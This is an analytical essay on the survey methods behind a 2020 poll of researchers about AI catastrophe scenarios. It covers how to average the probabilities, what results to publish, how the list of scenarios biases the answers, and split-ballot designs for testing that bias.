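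When each person has separate private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. If several experts each reach 90% from independent evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure. Multiplication would be a bad choice for a scenario survey because it would treat each respondent's answer as separate evidence. If all 75 respondents gave one scenario 20% and each of the other five 16%, multiplication would favour the first over each of the others by more than 18 million to one.

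Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, conclude that no single process for combining opinions is best in all circumstances. For a report on what researchers think, the arithmetic mean is the best default, shown alongside the median and geometric mean. If these measures rank different scenarios first, the summary should include the difference, because the top scenario then depends on how much weight a strongly held minority view should get.

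### What to publish

No set of averages can replace information about how each person's answers fit together. The table lists what organisers should publish and what is available from 2020:

| What to publish | What readers could learn from it | Available from the 2020 survey? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, median and quartiles for each option | Whether a few high answers drive the mean | In part. The summary gives ranges for the named scenarios, and quartiles only for "Superintelligence" |
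| Each respondent's top choice and the probability they gave it | Whether people have favourites, and how strong these are | No |
| Each respondent's total for groups of scenarios | How much probability takeover or human conflict gets as a whole | In part. The summary gives the median total for takeover but not the spread |
| Correlations between scenarios | Which scenarios the same people take seriously | Yes, in a comment |
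| Clusters of respondents with similar answers | Whether the group contains distinct schools of thought | No |
| Anonymised individual answers | Anything the organisers didn't think to calculate | No |

The most important omission is probably the spread of the takeover totals. A median of 50% could mean that most respondents considered takeover about as likely as everything else combined, or that half of them gave it around 90% and the other half around 10%. In the second case, the field would have one large disagreement that the list of six options concealed.

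Clarke posted the correlations when a reader asked for them, three days after the summary came out, and described them as weak. But when answers have to add up to 100%, some negative correlation is unavoidable. If six options have equally spread answers and the average correlation between them is ρ, the total can't vary, so

6σ² + 30ρσ² = 0, which gives ρ = −0.2

where σ² is the variance of the answers for one option. The average correlation would be −0.2 in a group of six certain camps and also in one where everybody leans only slightly. Weak correlations therefore don't show that respondents had no strong views. Correlations well above −0.2 would be more informative. If people who gave "Superintelligence" a high probability also gave one to Part 2, for example, that would suggest a group that worries about takeover in general.

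Interpreting clusters takes more caution, because most clustering methods will divide 75 people into groups even if their answers are random. Organisers can leave out a few respondents at a time and check whether the same groups reappear. A simpler method is to define three groups in advance and count the people in each: those who give more than half of their probability to takeover, those who give more than half to war and misuse, and those who do neither.

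According to Astral Codex Ten, the unpublished paper had graphs comparing respondents from different fields, but the public summary has no such comparison. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* reports that it took a while to agree on published statistics that every participant would accept. The organisers also found their promise of confidentiality frustrating when they wanted other people to help with the analysis.

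Future organisers could avoid much of this by listing the planned statistics in the invitation, naming an outside analyst, and asking respondents whether their six numbers may be published without their employer or job. If colleagues could still recognise someone, organisers could reasonably publish the top choices and group totals instead.

The organisers should also check that the planned statistics can distinguish different kinds of groups. *Lessons learned* suggests filling in the questionnaire about ten times as different imaginary people, then running the analysis on the answers. For a scenario survey, one set of made-up answers could represent undecided people, another opposed camps, and two more the kinds of mixtures shown in the first table. Both mixtures would have the same mean and mean absolute deviation, so the organisers would learn before the launch that they needed at least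 one other statistic.

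## Testing whether the list of scenarios produced the result

The 2020 scenario survey offered three kinds of AI takeover but only one kind of war. A list with one takeover option and three kinds of war would have been just as defensible, and one scenario might then have ranked clearly ahead of the others.

A list of scenarios can affect the result in two ways. If the organisers split one scenario into three, its probability spreads over three options, so each looks less likely than the whole without any respondent making a mistake. Respondents may also drift towards giving every option a similar share, whatever it covers. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are partitioned, or divided into options. If the drift is strong, the total for takeover depends on how many takeover options the list contains as well as on what respondents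 believe.

### Cars that won't start

Engineers use fault trees to sort the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how people respond when some of the branches are missing. The full tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

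Other participants saw a tree without three of the branches. For them, a faulty ignition belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have gained all the cases that the first group gave to the missing three, but it gained far fewer. Students who saw the full tree gave 8 cases to "all other problems" and 39 to three branches that another group didn't see. That group should have given "all other problems" about 47 cases, but gave it 14. Experienced garage mechanics came closer, giving it 22 cases when answers to the full tree implied 44.

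Both 14 and 22 are below 25, the equal share for a tree with four branches. Participants therefore neglected the catch-all as well as drifting towards equal shares.

In another comparison, Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, and participants judged that part of the tree more important. This split is the closest parallel to a survey that lists takeover three times.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for the neglect of the catch-all. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To separate these explanations, the experiment varied how credible the tree's source seemed and had participants list causes and sort causes as separate tasks. Failure to think of the missing causes was a broad threat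 to such estimates, and uncertainty about the branches added to it. Respondents to a scenario survey face a harder task, because most drivers can name a few more things that stop a car, while most of the unlisted AI scenarios of 2020 had no public write-up.

### Descriptions and what they bring to mind

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

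P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

When someone replaces a general description with a list of its parts, the total support stays the same or increases:

*s*(takeover) ≤ *s*(takeover by one system) + *s*(takeover by several systems)

If "takeover" and "anything else" each have a support of 3, takeover gets 50%. If the survey lists two kinds of takeover with a support of 2 each, together they get 4/7, or 57%. If the survey instead divides "anything else" into war and misuse with a support of 2 each, takeover gets 3/7, or 43%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions. People judged a hypothesis more probable when the question listed its parts, and less probable when the question listed the parts of its rival.

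They also found that the estimates for the parts, added together, exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Organisers could therefore ask, "Out of 100 catastrophes like this, how many would be takeovers?" This change is easy to make, but it won't solve the problem, because participants in the fault-tree study were already estimating the number of cases out of 100.

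Listing the parts of a category doesn't always raise the probability people give it. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses a 2004 experiment in which people judged death from disease less likely when the question mentioned pneumonia, an unlikely cause of death, along with "diabetes, cirrhosis, and other diseases". An implausible example can apparently make the whole category seem less plausible. So the three takeover descriptions in 2020 may have raised the total for takeover among respondents who found them convincing and lowered it among those who found them far-fetched.

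### The drift towards equal shares

In Fox and Rottenstreich's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), the wording of a question suggested different ways to divide up the possibilities, without adding new examples. Some participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will or won't be, which would each have a probability of 1/2 if they were equally likely. Others estimated the chance that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, with a probability of 1/7 each. Both questions describe the same event, but answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

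*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) collects the original figures. Across three questions like the one about Sunday, 49% of the 53 people whose wording suggested many possibilities gave exactly the equal share for that larger set, compared with 19% of the 41 people with the other wording. The effect evidently persisted when participants had relevant information. In another of the original studies, they read part of a letter recommending a job applicant, and their median estimate of the applicant's chance of success was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one candidate among several.

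These were small studies, so Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online. The drift appeared in most of the probability questions but was weaker than in 2003. There was no consistent support for it in one of the first study's three questions or in the only study of real choices, where 23% of the original participants had taken a riskier bet under one wording and 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, classifies the outcome as "mixed". The effect on probability estimates is probably real, but the original figures overstate it.

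The task in Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) was closer to that of a scenario survey. Participants saw a set of events that covered every possibility without overlapping, and gave each a probability. Across five studies, these probabilities were biased towards an equal share for each event. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. None of the older explanations of the fault-tree results could fully account for this bias. Those explanations were that listed events come to mind more easily, that people are unsure what a category covers, and that they infer what the researcher wants. Clearer descriptions and a more complete list would therefore reduce the bias but not remove it.

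### Whether experts resist it

Knowledge of the subject weakens these effects but doesn't eliminate them. The mechanics gave the catch-all half of what they should have given it, while the students gave it less than a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts with laypeople using pruned fault trees, and found that people who knew more were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing. In two of Fox and Clemen's studies, the drift towards equal shares also decreased as knowledge of the subject increased.

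Their last study tested leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people. These experts also leaned towards equal shares, so being good with probabilities doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the bias. Ding and Feldman also mention an experiment in which experienced human-resources professionals chose among job applicants. They picked a more varied group along whichever criterion the organisers had used to sort the candidates, such as nationality or university.

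A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start and found out why, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and the typical respondent in 2020 rated their own certainty at 2 out of 6. This is a reason to expect a stronger drift among researchers who study AI catastrophes than among mechanics. But unlike the participants in most psychology experiments, many of these researchers had spent years comparing the arguments for different scenarios, and may have had firm reasons for rejecting some scenarios.

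### A model with one unknown

A simple way to describe the drift is as a mixture of an equal share and what the person believes:

judged share = *w*(1/*n*) + (1 − *w*)*b*

Here *n* is the number of options, *b* is the person's underlying belief, and *w* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (none) to 1 (the person divides the total equally). For a group of *k* options, the equal share is *k*/*n* instead of 1/*n*.

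Suppose a respondent believes that 70% of AI catastrophes would be takeovers and that war, misuse and everything else account for 10% each. With *w* = 0.5, two different lists would produce these answers:

| | Three takeover options out of six | One takeover option out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for takeover as a whole | 50% | 25% |
| Judged total for takeover | 60% | 47.5% |
| Each takeover option | about 20% | 47.5% |
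| Each of the other three options | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Takeover clearly leads on the second list, while no option leads on the first. But takeover's total is higher on the first list, where it has three of the six options and so benefits from the pull towards an even spread across options. It loses its lead there only because the total is split among those three options.

Dividing the takeover option has a much larger effect than the pull. Without the pull, each takeover option on the longer list would get 23.3%, compared with 70% for the single option on the shorter list. The pull lowers that 23.3% to 20%.

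The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and *w* needn't be the same for both lists. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical theory of how people form estimates, offers one way to understand it. People estimate a probability by calling cases to mind, and they begin as if they had already seen a few cases of every option. If they begin with one case per option and then think of *m* more, the model above follows, with

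*w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Someone who thinks of only four cases has *w* = 0.5 when the list has four options and 0.6 when it has six. A mechanic who remembers 200 cars and sees seven branches has a *w* of about 0.03. The theory predicts a stronger pull for people who know less or feel less confident, which experiments have found. It also predicts a stronger pull for longer lists.

### Regrouping the 2020 answers

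In 2020, the means for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%. Respondents would have produced almost the same averages by dividing 100% equally among the six options, which gives 16.7% each.

Grouping the options gives takeover 49%, war and misuse together about 26% (probably a slight underestimate), and "other scenarios" 25%.

However, the three takeover options would get 50% in total if respondents divided the probability equally among all six options. A mean of 49% therefore fits both the possibility that takeover really accounts for half the probability and the possibility that nobody had any opinion. Adding up the answers afterwards doesn't remove the effect of the list, because respondents were looking at six options when they answered.

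With a value for *w*, the model can estimate what a list with one takeover option would have produced. Each group's share changes by *w* times the change in its equal share. For takeover, the equal share drops from 50% to 25%, so the estimate is 49% − 25*w*. For the others, it rises from 16.7% to 25% per option. The table divides the 26% evenly between war and misuse and keeps *w* the same for both lists:

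| Strength of the pull (*w*) | AI takeover | Other scenarios | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 27% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 28% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.72 | 31% | 31% | 19% | 19% |

Takeover, counted as one scenario, would have come first unless the pull (*w*) was stronger than 0.72. So for most values of *w*, whether there was a front-runner depends on whether the list counts takeover that way.

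The same reasoning limits how much the six-option list could have hidden. The pull can move a belief towards 50% but not past it. If respondents' average belief in takeover had been 70%, their total would have been above 50%, however strong the pull. The actual total was 49%, so if the pull was about equally strong for everyone, the average belief in the three takeover scenarios was no more than about half. The worked example shows how a list can hide a front-runner, but its 70% doesn't fit the 2020 respondents.

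### What individual answers rule out

Few respondents could have divided the total evenly, since 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 77% gave at least one 5% or less.

These figures limit *w*. In the model, even an option that a respondent considers impossible gets *w*/6, because the equal share still counts for something. An answer of 10% or less therefore requires *w* to be at most 0.6, and an answer of 5% or less requires it to be at most 0.3. If every respondent had the strongest pull that their answers allow, the average would be

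0.77 × 0.3 + 0.19 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.39

This limit also holds for respondents who skipped scenarios. If someone rated only four options, an equal share would be 25%, so an answer of 5% would require an even weaker pull toward equal shares.

A pull of 0.39 is too weak to have hidden a front-runner among the five named scenarios. If respondents' average underlying belief in one of them were 40%, the pull would have to be about 0.94 to lower its mean to 18%. With a pull of 0.39, means of 15% and 18% correspond to underlying beliefs of about 14% and 19%, so the named scenarios would be close together even without the pull.

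This calculation assumes that the pull affects all options alike, which may be wrong. A respondent might dismiss war and misuse with 5% each and then, unable to choose among the other four options, give each 22.5%. The calculation would put this person's *w* at no more than 0.3, although they divided 90% of the total evenly. The organisers could use their existing data to count how many people gave the same figure to every option they hadn't dismissed. If most did, the limit of 0.39 would be much too low.

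The share given to the catch-all option is further evidence that the list of scenarios did not produce the whole result. In the fault-tree experiments, participants neglected "all other problems" so badly that they gave it less than an equal share. In 2020, respondents gave "other scenarios" 25%, well above an equal share of 16.7%. Drift towards equal shares would have moved this figure towards 16.7%, and neglect would have lowered it further, so neither can explain it.

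This argument is weaker than it looks, because the one-hour rule may have led some respondents to put the probability of scenarios they weren't allowed to rate under "other". Some of the scenarios they had in mind were also variations on the named ones. A respondent whose preferred takeover scenario differed slightly from all three descriptions had a good reason to choose "other", whereas a car's ignition clearly belongs to one system. The 25% assigned to "other" shows that respondents didn't follow the list passively, but not that they had corrected for everything it left out.

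### Why the averages can't settle it

Flat averages fit both explanations because the formula for the group's mean has the same form as the one for an individual:

mean judged share = *w*(1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × mean belief

If researchers disagree so evenly that the mean belief in each of the six options is 16.7%, the formula gives 16.7% for every value of *w*. It also gives 16.7% when *w* is 1, however uneven their beliefs are. A reader who has only the means can't tell whether respondents disagreed, shifted their answers towards equal shares, or both.

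The spread of the answers is more informative, because the pull brings individual answers closer together while disagreement moves them apart. If everyone has the same *w*, the pull multiplies the mean absolute deviation by (1 − *w*). The deviation for "Superintelligence" was 13 points, so with *w* at 0.39, the deviation of the underlying beliefs would be about 21 points. If partition dependence affected the 2020 answers, respondents disagreed more than their answers showed.

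The drift could still have changed the totals for groups of scenarios by several points, and estimating that change requires answers to a different list.

### Merged and divided lists

The decisive test is a split-ballot experiment with two lists. The divided list has the three takeover scenarios, war, misuse and "other". The merged list has one takeover option, war, misuse and "other". The organisers compare the total that each group gives to takeover. If the list has no effect on beliefs, the two totals should match apart from chance. In the model, the difference between them is

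divided total − merged total = *w*(3/6 − 1/4) = *w*/4

so multiplying the difference by four gives an estimate of *w*. In the worked example, the difference is 60% − 47.5% = 12.5 points, and *w* is 0.5.

The merged option has to cover exactly the same catastrophes as the three it replaces. If it just says "AI takeover", respondents will count scenarios under it that those given the divided list put under "other". This would raise the merged total, while the drift would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out. The simplest solution is to print the same three descriptions in both versions, with three answer boxes in one and a single box in the other. Both groups then read the same examples, so a difference between their answers can't come from one group having seen more of them. A third version with only a short, general description of takeover would measure the effect of the examples,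 but a small field has too few respondents for it.

If only 75 people reply, the sample is too small even for an experiment with two versions. With about 37 people per version and a standard deviation of 28 points, the sample-size formula for comparing two wordings shows that the experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. It would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the 12.5-point difference in the worked example. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 79 people per version, or 158 altogether, and the organisers invited only 135. If the pull is no stronger than 0.39, the difference is at most about 10 points, and the experiment would need more than 250 people.

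The standard deviation of 28 points is an assumption, because the survey's public results don't include the spread of the takeover totals. It is a pessimistic value, about the same as if answers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 37 people per version could detect a difference of 13 points, which is almost sensitive enough for the worked example.

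A null result from such a small experiment would mean little. With a standard deviation of 28, the margin of error for the difference is about 13 points. The estimate of *w* is four times the difference, so its margin of error is about 0.5. Even if the two versions had identical totals, the results would be compatible with a pull of 0.5.

Organisers can make the test more sensitive without recruiting more people by dividing different scenarios in each version. One version would have three takeover options, war, misuse and "other". The second would have a single takeover option, two kinds of war (nuclear war and war with AI-enabled weapons, for example), two kinds of misuse and "other". Both lists have six options, so their length can't affect the comparison, and takeover's equal share drops from 50% to 16.7% instead of 25%. The expected difference becomes *w*/3, or 16.7 points when *w* is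 0.5. About 45 people per version would then be enough, and a survey of this field could reach that total of 90 with a response rate of 67%. The kinds of war and misuse would have to cover everything that the original options did, and it is harder than it sounds to write options that do this.

If organisers first tested the lists on machine-learning researchers, who are the larger group, they would probably overestimate the effect on AI safety and governance researchers, because the effect weakens as people learn more about a subject. The test would still be useful, because if the effect on machine-learning researchers were negligible, a large effect on safety and governance researchers would be unlikely.

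### Both lists for every respondent

Giving each respondent both versions would require fewer people. The number depends on how strongly each person's two answers correlate. About 24 people would be enough to detect the 12.5-point difference if the correlation were 0.7, and about 40 if it were 0.5. With all 75 respondents and a correlation of 0.7, the test could detect a difference of 7 points.

A careful researcher who has just given three takeover scenarios a combined 60% will remember that figure when a single takeover box replaces them. The researcher may then write 60% again, even though the first list influenced both answers.

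If each respondent sees both lists in random order, the organisers can analyse the first answers alone as an ordinary split-ballot experiment. Memory of an earlier answer can't affect these, and the second answers provide additional evidence. If the gap between the lists is much larger when comparing different respondents' first answers than when comparing each respondent's two answers, respondents were probably making their second answers consistent with their first.

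When the two totals differ, organisers could also show both to the respondent and ask which they stand by. Someone who gave takeover 60% on one list and 48% on the other would have to think about takeover as a whole, perhaps for the first time. Their final figure would be better considered than the first two, although they might just choose the midpoint.

### From broad classes to narrow ones

In a staged survey, respondents first divide 100% among a few broad classes, such as takeover, human conflict or misuse, and everything else. Within each class, they then divide another 100% among narrower scenarios. The organisers multiply the two percentages, so if a respondent gives takeover 50% and "Superintelligence" 40% within that class, "Superintelligence" gets 20% overall.

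This doesn't remove the drift, because the broad classes are also a list. With three classes, takeover's equal share is 33.3%, and the respondent from the worked example would give it

0.5 × 33.3% + 0.5 × 70% ≈ 52%

If the first stage asked only whether the catastrophe was a takeover, the equal share would be 50% and the answer would be 60%. Asking for ranges instead of single numbers doesn't help much either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that when untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities, their answers were still biased towards equal shares.

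Asking in stages stops the total for takeover from depending on how many kinds of takeover the organisers include. Suppose they add a newly popular takeover scenario. On a single list, takeover would have four of seven options, and the respondent's total would rise from 60% to about 64% without any change of opinion. In a staged survey, the total would stay at 52%, and only the division within takeover would change. This matters for a survey that organisers want to repeat, since most of the scenarios in the 2020 survey had become prominent only in the previous few years.

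When a survey asks about broad classes of scenarios before narrower ones, a respondent who finds one specific route convincing has to estimate its class before seeing that route, and may forget to count it. Listing the narrower scenarios under each class at the first stage would help, provided that each class gets about the same amount of detail.

With about 75 respondents, the most informative design would give everyone both the staged questions and a single six-option list, in random order and at least several days apart. For each format, the organisers would separately publish the answers from people who saw it first. They could report takeover as the leading class of scenario if it ranked highest in both formats, but if it led in only one, they would have to report that the ranking depended on the format.
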